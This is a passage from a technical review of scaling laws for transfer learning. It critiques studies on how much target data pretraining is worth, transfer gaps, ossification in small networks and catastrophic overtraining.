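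That conclusion is too strong. Both correlations were statistically significant (p = 0.016 and p = 0.002), so some association probably exists. The calculation also pools different target languages, whose D_T values are not comparable, and different amounts of fine-tuning data. This pooling adds unrelated variation, which could hide a stronger link. A D_T of 50 MB is also less than 1% of the 6 billion bytes used for pretraining, so even a small amount of hidden Finnish could matter.

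They also compared D_T with six measures of distance between languages, including differences in syntax, sound and geography. More distant languages transferred slightly less, but none of the correlations (−0.09 to −0.15) was statistically significant. Three source languages are too few to detect anything but a very strong effect.

In a more direct test, a network pretrained on Portuguese, which is close to Spanish, gained the equivalent of 164 MB of Spanish data, compared with 121 MB from English, 68 MB from Russian and 50 MB from Chinese. De Souza and colleagues suggest that knowledge common to all languages might account for half of the transfer. If the Portuguese figure represents the full amount, the common share is closer to 30 or 40%, based on the Chinese and Russian figures. The larger gain from Portuguese is hard to reconcile with their broader claim that transfer is unrelated to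 language proximity.

They also fine-tuned the networks to judge whether one Portuguese sentence follows from another. The network pretrained on Portuguese was right 85% of the time, compared with 82% for Russian, 79% for English and 66% for Chinese. Guessing would give 50%. The Russian network did better than the English one, the reverse of their order on Spanish text. With only 500 test examples, though, a three-point gap could be chance.

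### A bend near 51 megabytes

Twelve of the 27 values of D_T lie between 47.5 and 51.3 MB, while the others range from 26 to 175 MB. The interpolation method may explain much of this clustering. De Souza and colleagues drew straight lines between measured points on a plot of perplexity against data size.

For example, when Finnish is the target language, replacing Chinese with Russian as the source lowers the perplexity from 3.98 to 3.80 and raises D_T by 1.3 MB, or about 7 MB per unit drop in perplexity. Replacing Russian with English lowers the perplexity by a similar amount, to 3.57, but raises D_T by 26 MB, or about 111 MB per unit. The ratio also rises sharply for Indonesian, from 8 to 223 MB per unit.

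Linear interpolation produces this kind of jump at a measured point where a steep segment of the baseline's curve meets a flatter one. The paper gives the range of dataset sizes but not the sizes in between. The Finnish and Indonesian results imply that the bend lies at a D_T of roughly 51 to 53 MB. A baseline trained on 60 million bytes would put it at 54 million bytes, after subtracting the 6 million used for fine-tuning. That is 51.5 MB if a megabyte means 2^20 bytes, as it often does in computing. The published results therefore suggest, but do not prove, that 60 million bytes was one of the measured sizes.

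Just below a measured point, the straight line is steeper than the true curve, so networks with clearly different perplexities receive almost the same D_E. A smooth curve through the same points would spread these values out, mostly by lowering them. The Russian and Chinese values for Finnish and Indonesian are therefore close partly because of the method, though de Souza and colleagues took their closeness as a sign of common knowledge.

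Wide spacing between the sizes around 60 million bytes cannot explain everything. With German as the target, D_T already rises by 58 MB per unit of perplexity between 32 and 48 MB, so the German curve must have an earlier bend. The sizes also cannot all be ten times apart, because three of the four Spanish results, from 68 to 164 MB, lie on a straight line, and extending that line to 600 million bytes would give a perplexity below 1, which is impossible.

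The perplexities do not depend on interpolation. For Finnish, they range from 3.57 to 3.98 after pretraining, compared with 12.71 for the baseline. So pretraining on any of the three languages helped a great deal under these training settings, but the study does not establish that the amounts transferred were nearly equal.

### Units and training settings

Measuring text in bytes removes the tokenizer from the comparison, but a byte holds different amounts of text in different languages. In the usual encoding, an English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter two, and most Chinese characters three. Six million bytes of Russian therefore contain roughly half as many letters as six million bytes of English. The Russian and Arabic baselines have perplexities near 6 while the others are above 11, probably because the first byte of a two-byte letter mostly identifies the alphabet and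 is easy to predict. *ATLAS* addresses part of the problem by testing its models with a loss designed not to depend on the vocabulary, which makes languages easier to compare.

Training length can also distort the result. De Souza and colleagues trained on batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 bytes, so one pass through 6 million bytes takes only 11 or 12 parameter updates. They fine-tuned for ten passes, or about 115 updates. If the baselines also trained for ten passes, they had to learn a language from random parameters in 115 updates, and may have been limited by too few updates rather than too little data. A baseline with 60 million bytes would receive ten times as many updates as well as ten times as much text, but the calculation would attribute the whole improvement to the text. Hernandez and colleagues reduced this problem with early stopping.

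The learning rate can matter even more. In its main experiments, *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* trained 150-million-parameter networks on 4 billion tokens in total, including 4 million distinct tokens of target data. One comparison placed the target data at the end of training and changed only when the learning rate fell. Lowering it during the last tenth of training, instead of gradually throughout, had the same effect as using 28 times as much mathematics data. Under the gradual schedule, the learning rate is already close to zero when the target data arrives, so the network can learn little from it.

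The better schedule also beat standard fine-tuning, which starts a new learning-rate schedule after pretraining and discards the optimiser's running averages of past updates. The gain was equivalent to having 2.8 times as much data for instruction following, 6.4 times for mathematics and 9.9 times for code. A pretrained network's D_T could therefore change several-fold with the training schedule, even with the same pretraining data.

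The 28-fold figure is uncertain because the reference runs cover only a 16-fold range, from 4 to 64 million tokens. At least one of the two amounts behind the ratio must lie outside that range, where no measurements support the fitted law, although the paper describes all its estimates as interpolations.

### Python hidden in the English text

The English pretraining text in the 2021 experiment may have included some Python, since web pages about programming often contain code. The networks might then have learned Python from those examples rather than from English. To check this, Hernandez and colleagues tested larger pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned. These predicted Python about as well as networks trained from scratch on about 72 million characters of Python, an amount equal to 0.3% of the English dataset.

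They added a known amount of Python to the text, also 0.3%, and pretrained again, without counting the Python already there. If the original effective data had come only from hidden Python, adding the same amount again should have doubled it. The effective data rose 4.5 times instead, and they concluded that most of the original effect was transfer from English.

However, one would also expect doubling if the original effect came entirely from English and each added character of Python counted once. The result rules out both of these simple accounts.

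A little algebra shows what the control does measure. Let T be the effective data that comes from English alone, h the hidden Python, and m the effective value of each character of Python in the mix. With every amount as a percentage of the English dataset, and assuming that effective data rises in a straight line with the amount of Python, the two measurements give

T + m · h = 0.3

T + m · (h + 0.3) = 4.5 × 0.3 = 1.35

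Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 0.3 · m = 1.05, so m = 3.5. Each character of Python mixed into the English was worth 3.5 characters of training from scratch. But the equations do not determine T and h. The English text may have contained no hidden Python, in which case English supplied the full 0.3%. It is also possible that English supplied nothing and hidden Python made up 0.086% of the text, about 21 million characters, each worth 3.5 characters of training from scratch.

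Even in the second case, English contributes something, because Python is worth more mixed with English than alone. About 70% of the effective data would come from this combination, so the claim that most of the effect depends on English could still be right. But a network trained without any Python might then predict it no better than an untrained one. The control does not exclude this, and under the straight-line assumption, adding other amounts of Python would not either.

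Counting the hidden Python, or removing it and pretraining again, would answer the question. Removing it requires a filter that can detect Python. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* uses C4, a web dataset that excludes code by dropping documents that contain curly braces. This filter catches most C or Java programs but misses the many Python programs that contain no curly braces.

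## Does the same law hold for other data and other models?

Hernandez and colleagues derived their law from one kind of network, two pretraining mixes and one target. Later studies of other languages, photographs, DNA, particle collisions and medical scans found some of the same patterns but did not arrive at a single formula.

### From English to Chinese, Spanish and German

In 2021 Christina Kim, an OpenAI Scholar, repeated the Python experiment with human languages. She pretrained six transformers, with 3.3 million to 124 million parameters, on 26 billion tokens of English web text. She then fine-tuned them on Chinese, Spanish or German and compared them with models of the same size trained from scratch.

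With 8,000 tokens of fine-tuning data, English pretraining helped most in German, less in Spanish and least in Chinese. Kim also tracked D_F/D_E, the share of the total effective data that came from fine-tuning. This share, the inverse of the effective data multiplier, fell as the models grew and rose as the fine-tuning data grew. Pretraining therefore helped more with larger models and less with more fine-tuning data, as with Python. Its advantage disappeared at about 10 million tokens for Chinese and about 100 million for Spanish.

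Kim attributed the order of the languages to their similarity to English, but her setup could have produced part of it. She used a tokenizer built for English, which breaks Chinese into many fragments. Her Chinese text came from a question-and-answer site, while the Spanish and German came from a general web crawl. She also tuned the training settings only a little and suspected that the results depended on the learning rate.

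De Souza and colleagues avoid the tokenizer problem by measuring in bytes. Like Kim, they found that English pretraining was worth far less in Chinese than in German or Spanish, but they found it worth more in Spanish than in German, the reverse of Kim's order. The low value for Chinese therefore doesn't depend on Kim's tokenizer, while the order of German and Spanish is uncertain.

### A law with a transfer gap

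The 2021 formula has no term for the amount of pretraining. Mikami, Fukumizu and colleagues (2021) made that amount their main variable in *A Scaling Law for Syn2Real Transfer*. They pretrained networks on computer-generated images, which developers can produce in any quantity, and wanted to know when more images stop helping the networks handle real photographs.

In one study, researchers pretrained image-recognition networks on 1,000 to 64,000 synthetic scenes, using tasks such as detecting the objects in a scene. They then fine-tuned the networks on 1% of each of three standard photograph collections, or about 12,000, 1,000 and 200 images. For most combinations of tasks, the error on photographs fell as a power law in the number of synthetic images and levelled off above zero.

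The formula that Barnett fitted to language is the full version of their law:

L(p, f) = (A · p^(−a) + G) · f^(−b) + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, G is the transfer gap and E is the irreducible loss. More pretraining shrinks only the term A · p^(−a), while more fine-tuning data shrinks the whole bracket, including the gap's contribution.

With unlimited pretraining, the loss is G · f^(−b) + E, and unlimited fine-tuning data reduces it to E, whatever the values of p and G. The gap therefore limits what pretraining can achieve by itself, but not how well a network can perform when it also gets enough target data.

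Mikami and colleagues chose a product because, in a preliminary experiment, more fine-tuning data kept lowering the error along a power law, while more pretraining eventually stopped helping. They also derived an upper bound of the same form for simple two-layer networks. Earlier theory had instead added a pretraining error to a fine-tuning error, because it assumed that part of the network stays frozen during fine-tuning and keeps its mistakes. When every parameter can change, fine-tuning can correct those mistakes, which makes a product plausible. Barnett acknowledges that other formulas also fit these observations.

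Mikami and colleagues held the fine-tuning data fixed and used the term "transfer gap" for the level at which the error flattens. In the notation above, this level is G · f^(−b), so collecting more photographs lowers it but doesn't change G. If a task requires 90% accuracy and the error would flatten at 15%, no quantity of the same synthetic images will be enough. The developer would have to change the images, use a larger network or label more photographs.

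Larger networks had smaller gaps, roughly following a power law in model size. Scenes with several objects, varied lighting and varied backgrounds also reduced the gap, but adding textures to the objects increased it. The researchers suspect that textures let the networks identify objects by their surface and neglect their shape. The coefficient and exponent of the pretraining term were unstable when fitted together, so the researchers fixed the coefficient at 0.48 for every setting, and these estimates depend on that choice.

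### The gap for text and for DNA

Barnett used a model with 2.8 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of open language models whose developers saved copies, or checkpoints, throughout pretraining. He took 15 checkpoints, which had been trained on between 0.5 billion and 299 billion tokens of the Pile, a large public text collection. He fine-tuned each checkpoint separately on five datasets, using ten amounts of data from each, ranging from 10 to 1,100 tokens. Each of the 750 runs continued until the loss on unseen data stopped improving.

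The datasets were GPT-3.5-generated biographies from a fantasy world, a statistics textbook, recent mathematics papers, emails from the energy company Enron, and the genome of a house cat. The last column of the table is calculated from the fitted values and gives the loss above E that would remain after unlimited pretraining and 1,000 tokens of fine-tuning.

| Dataset | G (95% interval) | b | E | G · 1,000^(−b) |
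|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional encyclopedia | 2.57 (2.34 to 3.05) | 0.123 | 0.54 | 1.10 |
| Statistics textbook | 1.31 (0.95 to 1.98) | 0.126 | 1.37 | 0.55 |
| Enron emails | 0.60 (0.44 to 0.86) | 0.159 | 1.37 | 0.20 |
| Cat genome | 0.55 (0.52 to 0.60) | 0.228 | 2.68 | 0.11 |
| Mathematics papers | 0.17 (0.00 to 0.17) | 0.059 | 1.76 | 0.11 |

Barnett concludes that a small gap favours spending on more pretraining, while a large one favours spending on collecting target data. At the last checkpoint, the pretraining term for the encyclopedia is 0.05, compared with a gap of 2.57, so unlimited further pretraining on the Pile would remove only 2% of the loss above E. For the mathematics papers, it would remove about 20%.

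The cat genome has a smaller gap than the textbook, though DNA is nothing like English. Barnett expected the opposite and attributes the result to the genome's high irreducible loss. Most of the sequence is unpredictable to any model, so there is little to learn that pretraining could have missed. A dataset of random digits would be an extreme case, because a model only has to learn that each digit is equally likely. A small gap can therefore mean either that the model learned what it needs in pretraining or that the target data contains little to learn. The genome's losses also varied erratically, which makes its fit the least convincing of the five.

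The Enron emails are another reason to doubt that G measures a distance between kinds of data. They were part of the Pile, yet their gap is more than three times that of the mathematics papers, which appeared after the Pile was compiled. A general model may have learned what such emails look like and still need fine-tuning to learn that the next text will be one of them. In that case, G reflects both missing knowledge and the need to recognise the task.

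### The data equivalence and an absurd result

Since p^(−a) is infinite when p is zero, Barnett counts a model without pretraining as p = 1. As shown earlier, matching f₁ tokens of fine-tuning with f₂ tokens of training from scratch then gives the effective data multiplier

f₂ / f₁ = [(A + G) / (A · p^(−a) + G)]^(1/b)

For the fictional encyclopedia, A is 285, a is 0.73, and the last checkpoint comes after 143,000 steps. The bracket is then 287.3 divided by 2.62, or about 110. With b = 0.123, the exponent 1/b is 8.1, and the multiplier is about 4 × 10¹⁶.

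At that rate, fine-tuning on 1,100 tokens would match training from scratch on about 4 × 10¹⁹ tokens of the encyclopedia. Pretraining used only 3 × 10¹¹ tokens of general text, so each of them would replace more than 100 million tokens of the encyclopedia.

The number is absurd because the experiment had no from-scratch baseline. The least trained checkpoint had already been trained for 256 steps of about 2 million tokens each. When extrapolated back to a model with no pretraining, the formula predicts a loss of 122 nats per token after training on 1,100 tokens. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary would give a loss of 10.8. According to the formula, the model with no pretraining would need more than 500 billion tokens of the encyclopedia to do as well as guessing.

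The result also depends on the unit used to measure pretraining. If p counts tokens instead of steps, the same fitted curve has a larger A, and the multiplier becomes about 10⁵⁴. A real saving of data can't depend on this choice, but the multiplier does because it uses one unit of pretraining to represent no pretraining, and one token is much less than one step.

Leaving out the imaginary baseline only partly fixes the problem. Between the checkpoint at 256 steps and the last one, the law gives a multiplier of about 5,400, but the amounts of fine-tuning data differ by a factor of only 110. The power 1/b also magnifies small errors. Raising or lowering b by its standard error of 0.01 changes the figure of 4 × 10¹⁶ by a factor of roughly 20 to 30.

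The fitted gap is better supported, because it describes how the loss levels off across checkpoints that Barnett tested. Its exact size still depends on the assumed formula. On the encyclopedia, a version of the formula without E predicted held-out losses just as accurately, with the same typical error of 0.126 nats. A fit with a different floor would have a different b, and so a different multiplier.

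### A fixed stock or a constant factor?

The law with a gap gives a constant multiplier M, so its D_T is (M − 1) · D_F, which grows in proportion to the fine-tuning data. This would mean an α of 1 in the 2021 formula.

At the other extreme, α is 0 and pretraining is equivalent to a fixed amount of target data, as when the pretraining data is itself Python. Lin and co-authors (2024) include such a quantity in their rectified scaling law and call it the "pre-learned data size".

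| Account of pretraining | D_T when fine-tuning data doubles | Multiplier as fine-tuning data grows |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed stock of data | Unchanged | Falls towards 1 |
| 2021 law, English and code to Python | Rises 7% | Falls |
| 2021 law, English to Python | Rises 13% | Falls |
| Law with a transfer gap | Doubles | Constant |

In the Python measurements, the effect of pretraining is thus much closer to adding a fixed amount of data than to multiplying the dataset by a constant factor. Kim's results for Chinese, Spanish and German also count against a constant factor, because D_F/D_E rose as the dataset grew, and a constant factor would have kept it the same.

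The evidence from Hernandez and colleagues and from Kim supports this because they compared amounts of data. Merging loss curves would not have been enough to show it. Under the law with a gap, both curves approach the same floor, so the vertical distance between them shrinks to zero even though the horizontal distance on a logarithmic axis stays the same.

Barnett's experiments don't directly contradict the Python study. His largest fine-tuning dataset had 1,100 tokens, while the smallest in the Python study had 100,000. A curve that looks straight over his range could bend at larger sizes, and a fixed stock would make it bend once the fine-tuning data became comparable in size to the stock. Mikami and colleagues saw straight lines over a range of fine-tuning sizes, but they measured error rates in image classification. Li and colleagues' electrocardiogram results fit neither account.

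For language, the 2021 law is better for estimating effective data, and the law with a gap is more useful for judging whether further pretraining would help. Combining them would require an experiment that varies pretraining, fine-tuning data and model size, and that includes networks trained from scratch.

### Translation and summaries

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested a simpler product:

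L = A · X^(−a) · f^(−b) + E

X stands for one factor at a time, such as model size or the amount of pretraining data. The formula has no transfer gap, so increasing X without limit would bring the loss down to E. The researchers used models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, pretrained on English and German or on English and Chinese. They fine-tuned the models to translate or to summarise news, with up to 25 million examples, and checked the formula on settings they had left out of the fit.

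They compared this product with a sum of separate terms for X and f. On English-to-German translation, the product predicted the effect of model size better, with an average error of 0.0048 versus 0.0079 for the sum. For the amount of pretraining data, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.0068 for the product and 0.0069 for the sum. When the researchers updated all of a model's parameters, the sum did slightly better. The study therefore supports a product for model size but gives little evidence on whether the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning data multiply, as the law with a gap assumes.

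Zhang and colleagues' study also couldn't easily have detected a gap, because the amounts of pretraining ranged only from 84 billion to 283 billion tokens. Over so short a range, a curve that is about to level off looks much like a shallow power law. To save computation, they used checkpoints from a single pretraining run, which they admit is not ideal. The learning rate is still high at the early checkpoints, so these may perform worse than models that completed a shorter run. Barnett's checkpoints have the same weakness.

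Increasing model size usually improved the fine-tuned result more than adding pretraining data did, but the size of the difference depended on the task. The researchers caution that more creative kinds of writing might benefit more from large and varied pretraining data.

Besides fine-tuning the whole model, they tried LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights, and prompt tuning, which trains only a set of numbers placed before the input. These two methods worked best with a few thousand examples but gained less from additional ones, so their b was smaller. Under any law of this product form, halving b squares the multiplier if the other constants stay the same. The amount of target data that pretraining is worth therefore depends on the fine-tuning method, even for the same model and task.

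### Jets from particle collisions

Physicists can simulate as much data as they like and choose its content, which allows a cleaner test of how the pretraining mix affects results. In *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition*, Uslu, Whiteson and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on four mixes of simulated jets, the sprays of particles that quarks and gluons produce in high-energy collisions. They used about 25.6 million jets each time, then fine-tuned the models to sort jets into ten types. Because the amount of pretraining data stayed the same, it can't explain differences in results between the mixes, as it could in the 2021 study.

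They asked how to divide a growing computing budget C between a larger model and more fine-tuning data. The best amount of data grew as a power of C, and they estimated the exponent both from the best model size at each budget and from a formula fitted to all the losses. They did not calculate effective data.

| Pretraining data | Exponent on data, best-size method | Exponent on data, fitted formula |
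|---|---|---|
| None | 0.483 | 0.461 |
| Ordinary quark and gluon jets | 0.474 | 0.575 |
| Ordinary jets plus two-pronged decays | 0.735 | 0.712 |
| Ordinary jets plus three- and four-pronged decays | 0.717 | 0.689 |
| All of these | 0.776 | 0.751 |

With ten times the computation, a network without pretraining should become 3.3 times larger and receive 3.0 times as much data, while one pretrained on the full mix should become only 1.7 times larger and receive 6.0 times as much data. Uslu and colleagues suggest that good pretraining provides some of the benefit that would otherwise require more parameters.

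The large shift appears with both methods. The claim that pretraining on ordinary jets alone makes almost no difference has weaker support, because the fitted formula gives an exponent of 0.575, well above the 0.461 without pretraining. That formula fitted the losses poorly. The richer mixes were both more varied and more similar to the target task, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

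The result weakens the 2021 suggestion that β, the exponent on model size, depends only on the architecture and the target. Here the architecture and target stayed the same, but changing the source changed how much a larger model helped. The result doesn't refute the suggestion, because the exponents measure different things.

### What a CT scan is worth in MRI scans

Lee, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Transfer Scaling Laws for 3D Medical Imaging*, estimated the exchange rate between kinds of data directly. They trained networks to fill in hidden parts of three-dimensional scans from one domain at a time, such as CT scans of the abdomen, and measured the loss on each of six domains. For a network trained on its own domain i, they fitted

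L = E_i + C_i / T^(β_i)

where T is the number of scans drawn during training, counting repeats. For a network trained on another domain j, they kept the same constants and replaced T with τ · T. If τ is 0.5, two scans from domain j are worth one from domain i. There is no fine-tuning in this comparison, so τ corresponds to the zero-shot case in the 2021 study.

The table gives τ as calculated from the paper's breakdown of its training budget.

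| Target | Abdomen CT | Abdomen MRI | Brain MRI, T1 | Brain MRI, T2 | Head and neck CT | Head and neck PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdomen CT | 1 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Abdomen MRI | 0.47 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| Brain MRI, T1 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| Brain MRI, T2 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Head and neck CT | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 1 | 0.28 |
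| Head and neck PET | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.28 | 1 |

(T1 and T2 are two settings of an MRI scanner, and PET scans show metabolic activity.) For comparison, each character of English pretraining data helped the larger networks in the 2021 control predict Python about as much as 0.003 additional characters of Python would have.

Lee and colleagues describe transfer as strongly asymmetric, but these values give limited support for that. In nine of the 15 pairs of domains, τ is the same in both directions to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if each value had been fitted independently. The largest difference is between 0.49 and 0.35. For abdominal CT and MRI, the paper's graph also reverses the order, with 0.56 from CT to MRI and 0.42 from MRI to CT.

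They then used τ to choose a mix of scans for pretraining. At 100,000 draws, their mix reached an average loss of 0.0264, compared with 0.0365 for a mix proportional to the available data. After fine-tuning, their mix also gave better results on all nine medical tasks they tested, including recognising organs and outlining tumours.

The mix may be good for reasons other than the law. The researchers calculate that five of the six domains received only 45% to 72% as much effective data as under the proportional mix. Their losses were still 13% to 34% lower, although in the formula less effective data can only raise the loss. The paper reports a correlation of 0.992 between the changes in effective data and in loss, but this depends heavily on PET, the one domain that received more effective data.

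The formula also leaves out the transfer gap. It therefore implies that, with enough draws, a network trained only on PET scans would reconstruct an abdominal MRI as well as one trained on MRI, which is hard to believe. Lee and colleagues expect that τ could change at larger scales.

### Which patterns recur

| Pattern | Evidence for it | Exceptions and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models gain more from pretraining | Python, Kim's languages, synthetic images, jets | Electrocardiograms show the reverse, and Barnett tested one size |
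| The multiplier falls as target data grows | Python, Kim's languages | It rises for three electrocardiogram tasks |
| More pretraining brings smaller and smaller gains | Synthetic images, Barnett's text datasets | Zhang and colleagues tested too narrow a range to see a limit |
| Closer sources transfer better | Chinese gains least from English, and jets gain most from the richest mix | The Enron emails have a larger gap than newer mathematics papers |

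The numerical constants vary much more than these patterns. In Barnett's fits, the exponent on fine-tuning data ranges from 0.059 to 0.228 across datasets, so a value measured on one kind of text poorly predicts the value on another. The exponent on pretraining varies less, from 0.61 to 0.76. Barnett takes this as a sign that pretraining lowers the loss in much the same way regardless of the gap. But all five fits use the same 15 checkpoints of one model, so the similar values may reflect that particular pretraining run.

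## When does pretraining help less than expected, or do harm?

Pretraining can do harm, in which case D_T is negative: the from-scratch baseline needs less target data than the fine-tuned network to reach the same loss. The made-up baseline from earlier reaches a loss of 1.5 with 1 billion tokens of Python. If a pretrained network fine-tuned on the same billion tokens reaches only 1.55, which the baseline can reach with about 730 million tokens, then D_T is −270 million tokens, and pretraining has done as much harm as deleting about a quarter of the Python.

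The 2021 law can't describe a negative D_T, because k · D_F^α · N^β is always positive. A positive D_T doesn't rule out harm, though. A model pretrained for longer can end up worse after fine-tuning than one pretrained for less time, even if both beat the baseline. Fine-tuning can also damage abilities unrelated to the target data, and D_T does not measure that damage.

### Ossification in small networks

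Hernandez and colleagues found negative D_T far outside the low-data regime. With more than about 100 million characters of Python, their 1-million-parameter networks did better when trained from scratch than when pretrained first.

Small pretrained networks did not catch up with the baselines even with 10 or 100 times as much Python as a network of their size should need to reach 99% of its full performance. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification. The idea is that pretraining hardens a network's weights, so they adapt less well to new data.

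The baseline's loss curve is nearly flat here, so a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in data. This makes the sign of D_T more reliable than its size. For example, if the baseline reached a loss just 1% above the lowest possible, and a pretrained network stopped at the same loss after training on 100 times as much Python, pretraining would appear to have wasted 99% of that Python.

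Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining hurt small networks under one set of training settings. They compare pretraining to a bad starting point from which training struggles to recover. Limited capacity doesn't obviously explain the harm, because fine-tuning doesn't reward retaining English and could in principle overwrite it. If the starting point is the problem, the result could depend on how the network is trained. They did not test whether better tuning would remove the effect, but they acknowledge that it might, and that large networks might behave differently.

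Pretraining also did not shorten training when Python data was plentiful. Fine-tuning on large datasets took about as many passes through the data as training from scratch, while on the smallest dataset it took only half to a fifth as many.

### When more pretraining makes translations worse

Pretraining can also help less than expected when target data is scarce. In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) pretrained 3-billion-parameter models on web text in English, German, French or Romanian, or on a mix of English and one of the others. They then fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in pretraining to translate from English.

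They measured both the loss on translation data and the quality of the translations. One of their quality measures, BLEU, counts how many sequences of one to four words in the model's output also occur in a reference translation. When the pretraining text suited the task, BLEU rose with the amount of pretraining data D_p according to

BLEU = (log(A · D_p^α))^β

where A, α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the 2021 law. To describe how well the pretraining text suited the task, they defined an alignment score

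S = P_s · P_t + 0.7 · P_s + 0.8 · P_t

where P_s and P_t are the shares of the source and target languages in the pretraining text. For English to French, an even mix of the two languages scores 1, French alone 0.8, English alone 0.7 and German alone 0.

| Pretraining text | Alignment score | BLEU, English to German | BLEU, English to French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half English, half target language | 1 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
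| Target language only | 0.8 | Keeps rising | Keeps rising |
| English only | 0.7 | Keeps rising | Eventually falls or fluctuates |
| Neither language | 0 | Keeps rising | Eventually falls or fluctuates |

For French, whether more pretraining helped depended on how well the pretraining data matched the translation task. With 42 million or 210 million tokens of translation data, BLEU sometimes fell once the English pretraining text passed a certain size. The loss on translation data kept improving in the same runs, so a D_T calculated from that loss would have risen while BLEU fell. BLEU fell because the translations matched the references less closely, and its penalty for short outputs never applied.

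But the alignment score doesn't predict when this will happen. Pretraining on French or Romanian alone has an alignment score of 0 for translation into German, yet BLEU kept rising. The failures all involve one target language, and Isik and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They suspect that text in the output language helps more because the model has to generate that language.

With the full translation datasets, from 312 million tokens for Romanian to 21 billion for French, pretraining brought little or no improvement over training from scratch. This agrees with the falling multiplier in the Python experiments. However, the result is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of fine-tuning as 300 steps of 128 sequences of 512 tokens, or about 20 million tokens. At that length, runs with 42 million and 21 billion tokens of French available would have used the same amount of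 data, yet their results differ.

### Longer pretraining and more fragile models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, tested whether pretraining can go on for too long. They took the released pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them to follow instructions, using the learning rate that worked best for each.

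More pretraining can make a model perform worse after fine-tuning, an effect Springer and colleagues call catastrophic overtraining. Before fine-tuning, the model they studied kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion-token one on a test of instruction-following, and about 2% worse on several tests of reasoning and knowledge. This put it level with a checkpoint pretrained on only 1.5 trillion tokens.

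The decline did not appear in models with 7 billion parameters pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have reached the point where the decline begins.

OLMo-1B's checkpoints also differed in learning rate, which fell during pretraining. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 million to 90 million parameters on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero each time. They then added random noise to the weights. The same amount of noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. Past a certain point, this growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement from pretraining, so further pretraining made the noisy models worse.

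Fine-tuning had a similar effect. The researchers fine-tuned their 30-million-parameter models on six datasets with a tuned learning rate. As pretraining grew longer, the fine-tuned models eventually got worse at the fine-tuning task for two datasets and at predicting general web text for four, including Python code and mathematics problems. D_T for the target would therefore miss most of the harm.

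A simple mathematical model shows how the decline can arise. A two-layer linear network learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. Let σ_n be the strength of feature n, d the width of the network and γ² the variance of the noise later added to each weight. Learning feature n changes the expected loss after the noise by

2dγ² · σ_n − σ_n²

The first term is the extra damage from noise, and the second is the benefit of the feature. Strong features are worth learning, but once σ_n falls below 2dγ², each new feature does more harm than good. A similar result provably holds for fine-tuning if the new task differs enough from the old one. Penalising large changes to the weights delays the decline, but the network then learns the new task less well.

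### Learning rates and sharpness

Two 2026 studies attribute the fragility to sharpness, which describes how quickly the pretraining loss rises as the weights move. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the damage from fine-tuning as

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance the weights move and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. The same fine-tuning step does more damage to a sharper model. In the experiments, the formula usually overestimated the loss after fine-tuning, especially for models with long pretraining, so it works better as a rough upper limit than as a prediction.

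Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found that sharpness grew during the pretraining of all five openly available models they measured. Two of the models had trained at a constant learning rate until near the end, when the rate fell. Their sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from fine-tuning jumped at the same point.

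Rofin and colleagues conclude that the falling learning rate, rather than the number of tokens alone, drives overtraining, though they say their evidence can't establish causality. Their study replicates, in other models, the finding that fine-tuning does more damage after longer pretraining. It provides weaker support for the claim that longer pretraining produces a worse final model, because its main measure is how much the score drops during fine-tuning.

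The number of tokens probably matters too. Springer and colleagues lowered the learning rate to zero by the end of every small-model run, and sensitivity still grew with the number of tokens. But longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so these experiments don't fully separate the two causes.

### Chemistry and particle jets

Sagawa and Kojima (2026) found a weak link between pretraining and usefulness in chemistry (*How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*). They pretrained networks on up to 42.4 billion tokens to fill in hidden parts of molecules written as text, then tested them on 36 molecular property prediction tasks.

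Larger networks generally did better on these tasks, while longer pretraining helped less. A network with 4.9 million parameters made four passes through the largest dataset, and its pretraining loss kept falling, as did its loss on the molecules used in the tasks. But its average fine-tuned scores levelled off early, reaching their best values before the end of the first pass.

The researchers also tried a linear probe, which freezes the pretrained network and trains only a linear predictor on its internal values. Probe scores tended to get worse as pretraining continued, and on 26 of the 36 tasks, checkpoints with lower pretraining loss tended to score worse. This count comes from rank correlations, which use only the order of the scores, so some of the declines may be small.

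The pretraining task can matter even when the data stays the same. In *Pre-Training for Simulation-Based Science*, Elsharkawy, Birk and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on simulated particle jets using three tasks, separately and in every combination: classifying jets, generating them and filling in missing particles. They then fine-tuned the networks either to recognise jets from top quarks, using between 1,000 and 1.2 million examples, or to generate jets.

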